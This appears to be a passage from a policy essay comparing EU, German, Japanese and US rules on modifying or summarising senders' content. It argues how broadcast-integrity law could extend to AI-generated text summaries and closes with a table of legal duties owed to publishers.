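European law has a rule that protects the sender's version, but it covers only television and similar services. Article 7b of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, added in 2018, requires member states to ensure that nobody modifies these services, or overlays them for commercial purposes, without their providers' explicit consent. One worry at the time was that makers of internet-connected televisions would lay their own adverts over broadcasters' programmes. The directive's preamble gives the protection of editorial responsibility as a reason. A broadcaster answers to a regulator for what it shows, so others shouldn't be able to change it before it reaches the viewer.

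The directive leaves the details to member states, which may make exceptions to safeguard viewers' legitimate interests. According to the preamble, the broadcaster's consent shouldn't be needed for volume bars, subtitles, public warnings, or overlays that only the viewer starts or authorises for private use, such as a chat window.

Germany applies the rule through section 80 of its Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020. Nobody may alter the content or technical form of a broadcast or a broadcast-like online service without the provider's consent. Consent is also required to cover it with adverts or other programmes, or to shrink the picture to make room for them. Covering or shrinking is allowed without consent if the user triggers it "in the individual case", though generally not for advertising.

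If a similar rule covered text, its wording would distinguish between the clinic's four tools quite well. A patient who asks his browser to summarise a page, or selects the notice and asks for a simpler version, triggers the change in the individual case. A phone owner who switched on summaries months ago doesn't, and neither does a reader who finds a rewritten headline in Discover. The law treats a German broadcaster's programme differently from its phone alert about that programme, although the same newsroom wrote both and a false summary of the alert could do as much harm.

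Copying the rule word for word would be a mistake, however. The German exception for users covers overlays and resizing but not changes to the content, so it would forbid the simplified notice even when the patient asked for it. A rule for text would also have to let readers initiate changes to the wording, and it would need the accessibility exception that the directive makes for subtitles.

Explicit consent is the other difficulty. A television maker can ask each of the limited number of broadcasters it deals with, but a phone maker can't ask everyone who might send a message. The reasonable adaptation is to require consent only where the software replaces the sender's words under the sender's name and the recipient didn't ask for that particular summary. In those cases silence should count as refusal, and nobody has to wait for an answer because the phone can always show the original.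 The rule would also have to protect clinics and water companies, which have no editorial licence but have to answer the calls when their words are changed.

The Commission must evaluate the directive by 19 December 2026 and may propose changes, so broadcasters and publishers can use the review to argue for extending the directive to text.

### Japan and the United States

In a 2023 report on online news distribution, Japan's competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, warned that a platform that pays publishers very little for their articles may be abusing a superior bargaining position. Under Japanese law, this means exploiting a trading partner that can't realistically walk away, which is easier to show than dominance over a whole market. In December 2025 the commission began a fact-finding survey of search services that use generative AI. Such a survey can lead to guidance or enforcement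 but doesn't itself impose duties.

After Judge Mehta's 2024 monopoly ruling, the US Justice Department proposed a remedy close to the UK order. It would have let publishers refuse the use of their content in Google's AI without losing their place in search. In September 2025 Mehta declined to order this, partly for lack of evidence. The remedy in a US monopoly case also has to address the violation, which here was mainly the deals that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, and harm to publishers was only loosely connected with those deals.

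The UK regulator faced no such obstacle because its order doesn't punish past conduct. This is probably the main reason British publishers got a legal right to refuse and American ones did not, though the market evidence was much the same. American publishers can use Google's switch too, but outside the UK it is only company policy, and Google could withdraw it.

### What news organisations ask for

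In May 2025 the EBU and WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, launched "News Integrity in the Age of AI", which sets out five principles. Under these principles, AI companies should use news content only with its originator's authorisation and should fairly recognise its value. The original source should be apparent and accessible. AI tools should reflect a plurality of news media, and technology companies should enter a formal dialogue with news organisations about safety, accuracy and transparency.

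The principles are a non-binding negotiating position. They demand more on consent than any regulator has granted, since authorisation means opt-in, but ask only for a dialogue on accuracy. Those priorities seem wrong for anyone worried mainly about misquotation, because a publisher could license its articles under these principles and still find invented sentences under its name. Plurality is also in tension with authorisation, because if each newspaper may refuse, AI tools may end up drawing on the few that struck deals.

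The principles also apply only to news, so they do not cover messages from a clinic or a friend. The table shows which of these duties are legally binding and whom they protect.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let publishers refuse AI training and grounding | Google | Any web publisher, for answers shown in the UK | Binding since 3 December 2026; page-level control due 3 March 2027 |
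| Report impressions and clicks from AI search features | Google | The same publishers | Binding since 3 December 2026 |
| Attribute content clearly and accurately in AI search | Google | The same publishers and UK users | Binding, but only "reasonable steps" |
| Explain how it ensures and measures factuality | Google | The same publishers | Binding; no accuracy figures required |
| Attribute publishers' content to qualify for the UK choice screen | Search services and AI assistants that want a place | Users and publishers | Proposed |
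| Not abuse dominance when using publishers' content for AI | Google | Publishers in the EU | Binding in general; the Commission has yet to decide whether Google broke it |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | Providers of generative AI in the EU | The public | Binding, with the editing exemption |
| Disclose AI text that informs the public | Whoever publishes it in the EU | Readers | Binding, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
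| Not modify broadcasts without explicit consent | Platforms and device makers | Broadcasters and similar services | Binding through national law; doesn't cover text |
| Get authorisation, pay fairly and show the source | AI companies | News organisations | None; an industry demand |
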